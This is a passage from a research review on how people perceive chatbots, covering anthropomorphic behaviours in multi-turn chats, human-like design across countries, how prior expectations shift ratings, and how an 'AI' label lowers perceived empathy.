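Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured 14 behaviours that earlier research had linked to anthropomorphism. The behaviours belong to four groups:

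- claims to be a person, such as having had a childhood;
- claims to have a body;
- talk of inner states, such as feelings;
- relationship-building, such as showing empathy or telling users that their feelings make sense.

The researchers wrote 120 questions that invite such behaviour, such as "What was your favourite subject in school?", and had a model adapt each one to eight situations, two each about friendship, life coaching, careers and general planning. This gave 960 opening messages. A *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation, then continued each conversation to five turns. The researchers tested four models from 2024 this way: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three models judged whether each reply contained each behaviour, and a behaviour counted if at least two of them found it. One judge was the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet,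 so it also judged its own replies. The researchers measured the use of words like "I" and "we" by counting them.

All four models had similar profiles. Their most common behavior on the list was building relationships, which they did most in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Using "I" or "we" came second. Claims to have a body were rarer. When a simulated user who got anxious at parties asked how the model coped, one model answered that it takes deep breaths and steps outside for a few minutes if things get overwhelming.

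For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the model's first reply. A test that uses only one reply, like several in the previous section, would miss many of them. A reply was also more likely to show human-like behaviour if it came after another that did. The model may have continued in the same style, or the topic may have prompted the behaviour in both replies.

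Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether the behaviours affect real users. They had 1,101 people each chat for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show the 14 behaviours either often or rarely. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25.

The participants also wrote a short description of the chatbot, which the researchers scored by a less direct method. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, developed it to detect when a text treats something as human without saying so. Suppose someone writes "The chatbot asked about my trip". The method hides "the chatbot" and has a language model estimate how likely the gap is to contain a human pronoun, such as "she", or a non-human one, such as "it". The score for the sentence is

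A = log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun)).

A score of 0 means that both are equally likely. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. In the experiment, the typical description had a ratio of about 4 for the more human-like version and about 3 for the other. The second ratio is high for a chatbot that seldom did anything on the list. This may be because any account of a conversation uses verbs like "asked" and "answered", which normally have human subjects.

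Both measures show that the behaviours as a group make a chatbot seem more human. They can't show which behaviours mattered, because the instructions changed all of them together. Deciding which behaviours count as human-like is also hard. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, found 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in ChatGPT's replies under what they call a generous interpretation. Their examples of references to a body include the phrase "I see", which few users would take literally.

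### Design and sociability in ten countries

In the first study of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and it had been instructed not to claim to have a body or emotions. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, 78% rated it as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

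The researchers also asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. People mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it answered (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, compared with the 75% who ticked "conscious" on the questionnaire. Many of them probably ticked it because it was offered, and some may have meant only that the chatbot seemed alert to what they were saying.

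In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to four versions of the chatbot, which combined two designs with two levels of sociability. The human-like design had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal style and answers that varied in speed and length. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and a quick, neutral, consistent delivery. The sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to the facts.

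A human-like design, with a name and a delay in answering, raised the humanlike rating by 0.20 points on a five-point scale compared with a version that was neither human-like in design nor sociable. Sociability, expressed through warmth and empathy, had a similar effect of 0.18 points. Together they raised the rating by 0.39 points, about the sum of their separate effects. Users also wrote more to the version with both changes, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That version wrote more too, without being instructed to, and longer messages from each side may have led to longer replies from the other.

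### Differences between countries

In the first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found the chatbot more humanlike (3.98 out of 5 on average) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29). Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women, or between heavy and light users of AI. Heyselaar's explanation suggests that familiarity reduces anthropomorphism, in which case heavy users might be expected to find the chatbot less humanlike. However, people who find chatbots humanlike may also use them more, which could hide such an effect. The differences between countries may partly reflect rating habits, because people in some countries choose the high end of a scale more readily than people in others.

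The second study avoids this problem by comparing people in the same country who got different versions. Perceived humanlikeness rose overall, but not clearly in every country. People found the version with both changes significantly more humanlike than the plainest one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

The effects of making a chatbot more human-like differed between countries. In Brazil, a more human-like chatbot made people write more, want to use it again, see it as a friend and report more trust in it. In Japan, a human-like design without sociability made people trust the chatbot less, see it less as a friend and be less willing to use it again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may be more familiar with human-like machines, and therefore expect more of them and notice more quickly when something seems fake.

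That explanation came after the results, and the results are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest chatbot on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. At the usual threshold for significance, about five of these would look like real effects even if the versions made no difference. The safest conclusion is that a finding about American users may not hold elsewhere. Testing whether Brazilians and Japanese really differ in this way would require a new study with more people.

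### From seeming human to seeming able

Users who draw on their knowledge of people to judge a language model will probably also carry over their ideas about which abilities go together. If a friend writes a wise letter after a death in the family, it is reasonable to expect them to remember the funeral next week and notice when a joke hurts. We can infer a lot about a person from one good answer because the same understanding is behind the other things they do.

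With a language model, this inference is much less reliable. A chatbot can write the same letter and have no record of it the next day, depending on how its memory works. In the tests described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained other people's motives better than a human expert but then wrote a weaker reply, and models that handled conflicts well did not always do well among friends. People can also underestimate a model. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount dinner guests may not ask it how to seat two cousins who aren't speaking, although it might have given good advice.

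Some survey results suggest that people infer a model's other qualities from how well it converses. In the US survey, people who credited AI agents with social intelligence also tended to credit them with an understanding of right and wrong, although a pleasant conversation is poor evidence of such understanding. In the ten-country study, 90% of participants rated the chatbot as intelligent after four minutes of small talk. But general enthusiasm for AI could produce the same pattern, and making small talk in the participants' own languages does take some intelligence. A clearer test would show people one answer from a model, ask them to predict how it will do on another task, and compare their predictions with its performance.

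The six-country experiment found no sign that making a chatbot seem more human also makes it seem more able. The more human-like version scored higher on seven of the ten qualities that people rated, including warmth, personality and feelings, but not on competence, intelligence or consciousness. Users apparently distinguished friendliness from ability. Intelligence ratings may also have had little room to rise, if people in this experiment already thought the chatbot as intelligent as those in the first study did.

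For text chatbots, the experiment is a better guide than the earlier comparison of human and machine partners, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and changed only the chatbot. The comparison seems to suggest the opposite, since machines got lower competence ratings mainly when they looked different from the human. But many of those machines were robots, and people may infer limits from a robot's body that they would not infer from an emoji on a screen.

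### Why a mind does not guarantee trust

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested a common worry among critics, that people will trust human-like chatbots too much. In a game with real rewards, each participant could entrust between 0 and 100 points to the chatbot. Users entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and the least human-like versions. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is good evidence that any effect on the average user was small.

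The researchers think people trust a machine when it seems capable and appears to share their goals, and the human-like changes affected neither impression. The result applies to low-stakes chats about everyday subjects. Someone asking about a health problem or a loan has more to lose and may give more weight to a sympathetic manner.

The 146 studies of human and machine partners suggest a similar separation between attributing a mind to a partner and trusting it. People credited machines with far less capacity for intentional action, yet relied on them as much as they relied on people. Different studies measured these two outcomes, so the averages don't show that the same individuals did both. The same person could plausibly do both, because a partner with intentions may intend to cheat, and a machine without any could seem safer in a game with money at stake.

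In the US survey, people who rated current agents as more socially intelligent were more willing to seek out services such as a chatbot that suggests a break from work or gives directions in a hospital (rho = .404). Either attitude may lead to the other, since people who already want such a service have a reason to think well of it. A human-like manner that attracts users at first can also lead them to judge a chatbot more harshly once it lets them down.

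## How expectations set before use change the rating

When a company calls its chatbot brilliant, users may rate the chatbot higher because they see what they expect to see, or lower because it falls short of the description. Researchers have theories for both outcomes, and experiments with chatbots have found both.

### Assimilation and contrast

Expectation-disconfirmation theory comes from research on customer satisfaction, and researchers often trace it to a 1980 paper by Richard Oliver. Customers form an expectation before they use a product, then compare it with how the product performs. A guest who saw ugly photographs of a hotel before booking may be happier with a decent room than a guest who saw beautiful ones. The theory also predicts that people revise their expectations as they gain experience, so a misleading description should matter less the longer they use the product.

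Judee Burgoon's *expectancy violations theory* makes a similar prediction about conversations. Unexpected behaviour draws attention, and people then judge it as good or bad, so a pleasant surprise can leave a better impression than equally good behaviour that they expected. *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory* (Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues, 2016) tested this with embodied agents, which are computer partners with a face or body, during a decision-making task. Pleasant surprises helped, but agents that fell short of high expectations did no worse than agents that confirmed low ones.

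Psychologists call it *contrast* when a rating moves away from the expectation and *assimilation* when it moves toward it. Assimilation happens because people interpret what they see in light of what they expected. A user who thinks a chatbot is kind may read "That sounds hard" as sympathy, while one who thinks it is manipulative may read it as a sales technique.

A simple rule can describe both:

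R = p + a(e − p)

R is the rating, p is how well the chatbot seems to perform, e is what the user expected, and a is how strongly that expectation affects the rating. Suppose two users both see a performance worth 5 on a seven-point scale, but one expected 6.5 and the other 3.5.

| Pull of expectation | Rating by the user who expected 6.5 | Rating by the user who expected 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2 (assimilation) | 5.3 | 4.7 |
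| a = 0 (no effect) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| a = −0.2 (contrast) | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The rule is only an illustration, and the pull may well differ between small and large surprises. If two groups see the same performance, the pull is the difference between their ratings divided by the difference between their expectations. In the first row, that is 0.6 divided by 3, or 0.2. A researcher who doesn't measure expectations can therefore tell which way a description moved the ratings, but not how strong the pull was.

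### A chatbot that supposedly cares

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to try out a chatbot for mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Some participants first read that the chatbot cared about its users' well-being, some that it would try to deceive them, and some that it had no motives. About half then talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and the others to a version of ELIZA, a program from 1966. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

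| Chatbot and statement | "Caring" | "No motives" | "Manipulative" | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 | Yes |
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 | Yes |
| GPT-3 gives effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 | Yes |
| ELIZA is empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 | No |
| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 | No |
| ELIZA gives effective mental health advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 | No |

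The ratings of GPT-3 show assimilation, meaning they moved toward what the descriptions led people to expect. But the descriptions had no significant effect on whether people found GPT-3 repetitive or thought it often failed to make sense. Users can see repetition on the screen but have to guess at a motive, so a description can more easily influence their judgment of the motive.

ELIZA's users mostly agreed that it often said things that made no sense, whichever description they had read. A description apparently does little to improve the rating of a chatbot that is plainly failing. The researchers tested the two chatbots separately, so their tests don't show whether the descriptions mattered more for GPT-3. But the gap in empathy ratings between the "caring" and "manipulative" descriptions was 1.36 points for GPT-3 and 0.34 for ELIZA, and a rough calculation from the published averages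 suggests that a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who read the caring description came to see the chatbot as caring, but only 44% of those who read the manipulative one came to see it as manipulative. Ratings differed more by what people believed than by what they had read. Users who thought GPT-3 was caring gave it 5.42 for empathy, and those who thought it was manipulative gave it 2.94. However, the researchers asked about these beliefs after the conversation, so a good conversation may have produced the belief. The ratings in the table don't have this problem because the descriptions were randomly assigned.

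The researchers also describe a feedback loop, in which users who believe the chatbot cares write more warmly and get warmer replies. The evidence is stronger for a negative loop than for a positive one. When users thought GPT-3 was manipulative, messages from both sides became slightly more negative as the conversation went on. When they thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one of two measures, but the users' messages did not. These groups also depend on what users believed after the conversation, and a conversation that became negative could itself have made them more suspicious.

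If descriptions change how users write, some of the assimilation in the table may come from real differences in GPT-3's replies. Under the rule, that part would count as a change in p, not as the pull of the expectation.

### Models described as better or worse than they were

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied both the model's description and its real capability in the same experiment. Each of 162 people in the United States used one of six models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before using it, they saw a page that named a model from the same family and gave its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were really using for a third of the participants, a more capable model for another third (the "oversold" group), and a less capable model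 for the rest (the "undersold" group).

With the model's help, everyone tried to recreate a picture, then wrote a message applying for a sales job, and then invented funny phrases from sets of initials. One of the better entries for BLMPF was "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films". GPT-5 scored what they produced.

The page affected first impressions. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, the initial averages were 5.46 for the oversold group, 5.33 for the accurately informed group and 4.79 for the undersold group. Most of the effect came from underselling, and only the undersold group's average differed significantly from the accurately informed group's. People may already expect so much of a well-known model that praise adds little. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use followed the same order but were closer together, at 4.21, 4.05 and 3.96 out of 5.

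The groups also worked differently, mainly on the initials. Oversold users sent more messages in quicker succession, and their messages were shorter and more often bare commands such as "Try again". Undersold users more often built on the model's last suggestion. The phrases oversold users submitted were also closer to the model's wording.

A more flattering description of the model had no significant effect on the quality of the results (0.14 standard deviations), while each step up in the model's real capability raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Real capability affected the scores for the initials and the job application but not for the picture, because the same image generator drew every picture.

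After the tasks, the oversold group's ratings of the model fell and the undersold group's rose. The researchers then looked for predictors of these changes. Each coefficient in the table is the number of standard deviations by which the change in a rating goes up when the predictor is one standard deviation higher.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
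|---|---|---|
| Quality of what the person produced | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model had met the person's expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in the person's confidence in doing the tasks with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

All the coefficients were significant except those for quality. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, and that users' ratings reflect what they were led to expect at least as much as they reflect the model itself.

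### Whether the gap lasted

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers don't report average ratings for the three groups after use, or any test of whether the groups still differed. Their appendix compares every pair of groups before use, but its chart of ratings before and after use combines all three.

The changes in the ratings cannot fill this gap, because a change depends partly on where a person started. If both groups had finished with the same average intelligence rating of 5.2, the oversold group's average would have fallen by 0.26 and the undersold group's would have risen by 0.41, even though the page no longer had any effect. The researchers also found that larger mismatches between the page and the model went with larger changes, but this too would happen if the page's effect had vanished.

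The groups also had different models. Nobody can oversell the best model or undersell the worst, so two thirds of the oversold group used a model from the bottom tier and two thirds of the undersold group used one from the top. If oversold users did finish with the higher ratings, the result would be impressive because most of them had weaker models. But the difference in models could also explain much of the difference in working style, since users have good reason to type "Try again" when a model keeps producing bad jokes. The researchers accounted for the model's capability when they analysed the quality of the results, but apparently not when they compared working styles.

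The predictors are hard to interpret as well. It is unsurprising that someone who says a model exceeded their expectations now rates it higher than they expected to. The researchers reply that the questions used different scales and came at different times, and that confidence is a judgment of oneself, not of the model. This is true, but a user who feels that things went well will probably give better answers to all of these questions. The quality scores were also noisy, which makes any real link with quality look smaller. GPT-5's scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.30), about as well as the human raters agreed with each other.

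The study also has smaller problems. The paper describes the first questionnaire as coming before the page that was supposed to influence it, which contradicts the results. This may be a writing error, because such a large difference in perceived intelligence would be very unlikely if people had not yet seen the page. The researchers also did not correct their p-values for the number of tests, although they measured 17 kinds of behaviour on each task. The evidence for a difference in initial intelligence ratings (p = 0.0009) is strong enough that this hardly matters, but the difference in usefulness (p = 0.029) is less secure. The descriptions seemed to matter most in the initials task, which was the most open-ended and always came last, so either could be the reason.

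The tasks were also mostly not social. Writing to an employer takes some skill in persuasion, and a joke needs a sense of the audience, but participants did not rate whether the model had understood or comforted them. The researchers extend their conclusion to public leaderboards based on users' preferences, although the best-known one hides the models' names until people have voted. The experiment shows that a description can change people's first impression of a model's intelligence by two thirds of a point, and that the quality of the work depended on which model they actually used. It remains unclear whether the description still affected people's ratings after they had used the model.

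### A toddler that books flights

Contrast appeared clearly in an experiment by Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants planned a holiday from Montreal with a travel "bot" that was secretly a person. The researchers had hired customer-support workers to play the bot, trained them to answer in a neutral tone, and did not tell them how they had described the bot to each participant. The descriptions likened it to someone competent or incompetent, and warm or cold:

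- a trained professional travel assistant (competent and warm);
- a shrewd travel executive (competent and cold);
- a toddler (incompetent and warm);
- an inexperienced teenager (incompetent and cold).

A fifth group got no description. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected that the bot was human, which left 140.

Before the conversation, people expected more of a bot with a competent description, and afterwards they gave it lower ratings.

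| Average on a five-point scale | Competent description | Incompetent description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability, after use | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Intention to keep using it | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 3.69 | 4.39 |

The researchers measured expectations and ratings with the same questions, so we can calculate the pull, a. The two groups' expectations differed by 0.69 points and their later ratings by −0.44, so a is about −0.64, which is strong contrast. This assumes that both groups saw the same performance, which is plausible because the hidden workers did not know the descriptions and the researchers found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used.

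Khadpe and colleagues explain the result by saying that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent bot makes mistakes. Their own figures don't quite fit this explanation. On average, people who had read a description of the bot as competent also rated it higher after use than they had expected to. They were just less pleasantly surprised than people who had expected a toddler or a teenager. This resembles Burgoon and colleagues' result, in which pleasant surprises helped but disappointment did no extra harm.

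Warm descriptions made people behave more sociably toward the bot but did not clearly make them think it was warmer. People who had read a warm description were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85), wrote more words to it and talked to it for about four minutes longer. Khadpe and colleagues count this as partial support for assimilation. But ratings of the bot's warmth after use hardly differed (3.64 against 3.50). That difference was only 17% of the 0.82-point difference in expectations, and it was not statistically significant.

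A second experiment varied the gap between expectation and performance. The researchers described the bot as a toddler, a middle schooler, a young student, a recent graduate or a trained professional, with about 20 people in each group. Another group got no description and afterwards judged the bot about as competent as a recent graduate. Intention to keep using the bot was 4.42 among people who had expected a toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. The descriptions other than the toddler did not differ significantly from one another.

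Nearly all the benefit came from describing the system as absurdly incompetent, whereas a constant effect of expectations would have lowered ratings steadily as the described competence rose. People may also have changed the standard they used, since finding a hotel in Berlin with a spa would be extremely impressive for a toddler. In that case, the higher ratings would be weak evidence of how good the service seemed.

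In a third study, 80 people read the descriptions without using the bot. Their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 out of 5 when the description suggested competence and 1.5 when it suggested incompetence, so the findings don't mean that companies should advertise a bot by comparing it to a toddler. Outside an experiment, many people who might have been surprised by a product after reading a modest description would never use or rate it. Those who do use it have usually been attracted by something, such as praise.

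Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent description and lowering their expectations once the conversation begins. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) gives the real example of a chatbot from the messaging company Slack that introduces itself as "just a bot". However, in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), showing users how an AI search assistant worked made violations of their expectations more stable but lowered their satisfaction.

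### Human-like chatbots and angry customers

Expectations can also depend on whether people think a chatbot is human. Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021), in *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions*, had 175 people talk to a program with either good or poor conversational skills. They told some participants that it was a computer and others that it was a person. Participants' expectations changed their evaluation of the program beyond what its performance could explain. According to *Conversational Agents or Human Interaction?* (Bauer College of Business, 2021), a summary from Grimes's university, people expected more of a partner they took for a human, and low expectations softened the effect of a poor performance. This suggests that disappointment does lower ratings, unlike in Burgoon and colleagues' experiment. However, telling people that a partner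 is human affects how they interpret its words as well as what they expect of it.

A company can make a chatbot seem more human, without lying about what it is, by giving it a name and a face. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues studied how this affects customers who are already angry. In one experiment, participants imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken and that the replacement would come too late. In the version meant to make them angry, the delivery had also been late and customer service had already passed them from one person to another. Participants then used a scripted chat with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a picture and wrote as "I".

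Angry customers gave Jamie, the human-like chatbot, 2.09 stars out of 5 and the automated center 2.58. Customers who had read the neutral version gave Jamie 3.44 and the center 3.16, but this difference was not significant. Crolic and colleagues argue that a human-like chatbot raises everyone's expectations of what it can do, but that angry people are quicker to blame and punish it when it falls short.

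Three further experiments support parts of this explanation. In one, the penalty did not appear when the chatbot solved the problem. In another, the human-like design raised people's expectations before the chat, which helped explain why angry customers were less willing to buy from the company. In the third, the penalty went away when the researchers lowered people's expectations of the human-like chatbot beforehand. This is the strongest evidence that expectations cause the penalty, because the researchers changed the expectations directly.

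The researchers also repeated the camera experiment with a sad story instead of the angry one. Sad customers preferred Jamie, by 2.53 stars to 1.90. If raised expectations were enough to produce contrast, sad customers would have marked Jamie down too. The same design, presumably raising expectations just as much, can therefore help or hurt depending on the user's mood. This matters for judgments of social skill because people often turn to chatbots when they are upset.

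Results from real customers show a similar pattern but are less convincing. Crolic and colleagues analysed 461,689 chats with a phone company's chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon face and a list of likes and dislikes. Customers who used angry words were less satisfied if they also addressed the chatbot by name, but using the name made no difference among customers who showed no anger. The result was barely statistically significant, and customers had rated only 7.5% of the chats. The angry customers who used the name may also have been angrier than their count of angry words shows.

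The chatbots in these studies were much weaker than current ones. In the camera experiment, for example, people chose many of their answers from menus. Today's models fail less often at simple service tasks, so such disappointments should be rarer, but users may also expect more.

Newer work suggests that human-like behaviour can still lead people to expect more than a model delivers. Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, had 48 people write with an AI editor. The most human-like version made suggestions while people were still typing and moved a visible cursor through the text. The cursor helped people understand what the editor was trying to do, but some felt watched or judged. The suggestions were timely but often did not fit what the writer had in mind. A colleague reading over their shoulder would usually know what the text was for, and people seem to have missed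 that in the editor.

### A week among artificial followers

In all of these experiments, people used the system for a single session. In *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) followed 20 people who kept a diary for seven days while using Social.AI, a social network where AI agents play all the user's followers. Users choose what kinds of followers to have, write a post and immediately get a stream of replies.

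The participants brought social expectations to these followers, and at first the followers met some of them. Later, a sense of loss and fatigue replaced many of the good impressions. They complained that the replies were all alike, the connections were shallow and the followers flattered them too much.

This looks like a contrast effect, in which early hopes made the later days seem worse. It could also be ordinary boredom, or people may have learned something true about the followers. One flattering reply is pleasant, but people need a few days of flattery about everything to notice that it means nothing. The rule's perceived performance p would then have fallen, which could explain the decline without any pull from the expectation. Without a group that started with lower hopes, we can't tell from the diaries which explanation is right.

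Yu and colleagues also analysed 883 public comments about the app, which were more sceptical than the diaries. They counted 238 comments about risks and only 36 from people who felt supported. In a comment about reasons for using the app, one person wrote that they felt lonely on networks of real people because nobody responded, "But these bots feel pretty real to me." Many commenters may never have used the app, so their comments are better evidence of people's expectations than of how they would rate it. A sceptic who tried it might be pleasantly surprised, or might find the replies as empty as they expected.

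### What decides between the two outcomes

One possible factor is how ambiguous the performance is. When it is unclear whether a reply shows real concern, people can rely on their expectations to decide, but they can easily see whether a flight is booked. The results for GPT-3 and ELIZA fit this idea, as does the contrast in the travel experiment. But no experiment here varied ambiguity alone. GPT-3 was also better than ELIZA, and ratings near the bottom of a scale have little room to fall. If the idea is right, assimilation should be common when people judge social skill, because comfort and understanding are hard to check.

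In their second experiment, Khadpe and colleagues directly tested how the size of the gap between expectation and performance affects ratings. They found a contrast effect when the bot far exceeded expectations, and little effect otherwise. They did not test large disappointments, which would need a bot that performs badly. Their findings also come from a person posing as a bot, who exceeded the average expectation under every kind of description.

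The effect of an expectation may depend on what it is about. Khadpe and colleagues varied expectations of warmth and competence in the same experiment, and found contrast for competence and some assimilation for warmth. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' descriptions of motives, which are closer to warmth, also produced assimilation. This pattern is not yet firmly established. Ratings of warmth barely moved in the travel experiment, and if the gap Morabito and colleagues reported did last, descriptions of competence can produce assimilation too.

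Crolic and colleagues found that the user's mood and whether the chatbot solved the problem both made a difference. In *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, a study of emotional support, Rheu, Dai and colleagues (2024) presented a chatbot as an expert or a non-expert and had it give either generic feedback or feedback that responded to what the user had said. People rated the responsive chatbot more favourably. Such experiments are especially useful because they can compare the effect of how a chatbot is described with the effect of how well it behaves.

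None of these studies tested whether the rating depends on when it is taken. A user who expects a lot might judge the first few replies more favourably (assimilation), then be disappointed a week later and rate the chatbot lower than they otherwise would (contrast). The Social.AI diaries are compatible with this, but they had no comparison group. To test it, researchers would need to give people different descriptions of the same chatbot and have them use it for several weeks, rating it along the way. Asking whether the chatbot met expectations could itself affect the ratings, because the question reminds people to make the comparison. Khadpe and colleagues avoided this by asking about expectations beforehand and the experience afterwards, without asking people to compare the two.

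## What changes when people are told that a machine wrote the words

The label "AI" above a message also shapes what readers expect from it. Several experiments have measured how this label affects judgments of empathy. Some found that it clearly lowers ratings, while others found that machines are rated above people even when readers know which is which. Most of this disagreement disappears once we separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text.

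### Three kinds of empathy

Psychologists use the word "empathy" for several different things. Festor and colleagues, who ran the experiments on break-up advice, distinguish three:

- *cognitive empathy*, which is understanding what someone feels;
- *emotional empathy*, which is feeling it too;
- *motivational empathy*, which is caring about the person and wanting to help.

Suppose a woman's dog dies after she put off taking it to the vet. A friend who notices that she feels guilty as well as sad shows cognitive empathy. If he tears up too, he shows emotional empathy, and if he brings her dinner because he wants her to feel better, he shows motivational empathy.

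Most people expect little empathy from machines. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 199 US adults how capable of concern, pity and understanding they expected humans and AI systems to be. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 6.41 for humans and 2.69 for AI. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), people who used chatbots for support described AI as understanding and helping them, but missed the sense that it shared their feelings or cared. If an AI label affects ratings through such beliefs, it should lower ratings of emotional empathy (sharing feelings) and motivational empathy (caring) more than ratings of cognitive empathy (understanding).

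### The same words under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and received a reply written by GPT-4. Those who believed another participant had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who believed an AI had, a small to medium difference.

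Across the studies, people also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones when they believed the reply came from a person. Knowing that machines have no feelings could explain why people rated the reply as less empathetic, but not why it did less to make them feel better.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study as a class project, with a newer Google model writing the replies. The 272 people left after exclusions rated replies labeled as human 0.47 standard deviations more empathic than replies labeled as AI. The average ratings were 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label, so people who thought a machine had answered them still found the reply very empathic.

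Both teams also looked at the three kinds of empathy separately. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes an experiment in which Rubin and colleagues had the AI emphasise one kind in each reply. The label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that emphasised understanding (cognitive empathy), but it lowered ratings of those that emphasised sharing the feeling (emotional empathy) or caring (motivational empathy). Zhao asked people to rate all three kinds in the same reply. The label significantly affected ratings of emotional and motivational empathy, while its effect on cognitive empathy was smaller and just missed significance (p = 0.078). Because that result is only weak evidence of no effect, the experiment with separate replies is the better test.

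The AI label lowered ratings of the medical advice mentioned earlier by a similar amount, 0.27 standard deviations for empathy. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024) showed 1,050 people four exchanges on subjects such as giving up smoking. In addition to the human and AI labels, a third label named a doctor and an AI as joint authors. This third label was the true one, because a doctor had edited ChatGPT's drafts, but it lowered ratings about as much as the AI label did.

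In a second experiment with 1,230 people in the UK, both labels that mentioned AI also made people less willing to follow the advice. The researchers then offered everyone a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Among people shown the human label, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the AI label and 22.9% for the combined label. These differences were not significant, so people apparently stayed curious about the service even though they rated the advice lower when a label mentioned AI.

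*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied both who wrote a reply and who participants were told had written it. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and got a reply from a person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, labeled as written by either a person or AI. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were truthful, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by the chatbot and by a person.

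Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used the same design for medical questions from the Reddit forum AskDocs. Each of 1,454 people imagined being the patient who had asked a question, then read one reply, written by either a doctor on the forum or ChatGPT. The table shows their average empathy ratings on a five-point scale.

| Who wrote the reply | Label "physician" | Label "chatbot" |
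|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the doctors' replies, while labeling a reply as a physician's added about 0.3 points, regardless of who wrote it. ChatGPT's replies received the highest rating when they were labeled as a physician's. Coders who did not know who wrote each reply found that ChatGPT's replies acknowledged patients' feelings more and that the doctors' replies seemed more rushed (2.42 out of 3, against 1.11 for ChatGPT's). The doctors were answering strangers in their spare time, so the gap is weak evidence of how they write to their own patients.

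The way the researchers screened participants weakens the evidence on the label. They recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed several checks, such as correctly naming the stated author. That left 978 people with the physician label but only 476 with the chatbot label. If the groups were about equal at the start, the checks excluded more than half of those with the chatbot label. Some may have named the wrong author because they assumed that doctors answered the questions on a forum called AskDocs. Those who noticed the word "chatbot" may have had stronger opinions about chatbots than those who missed it.

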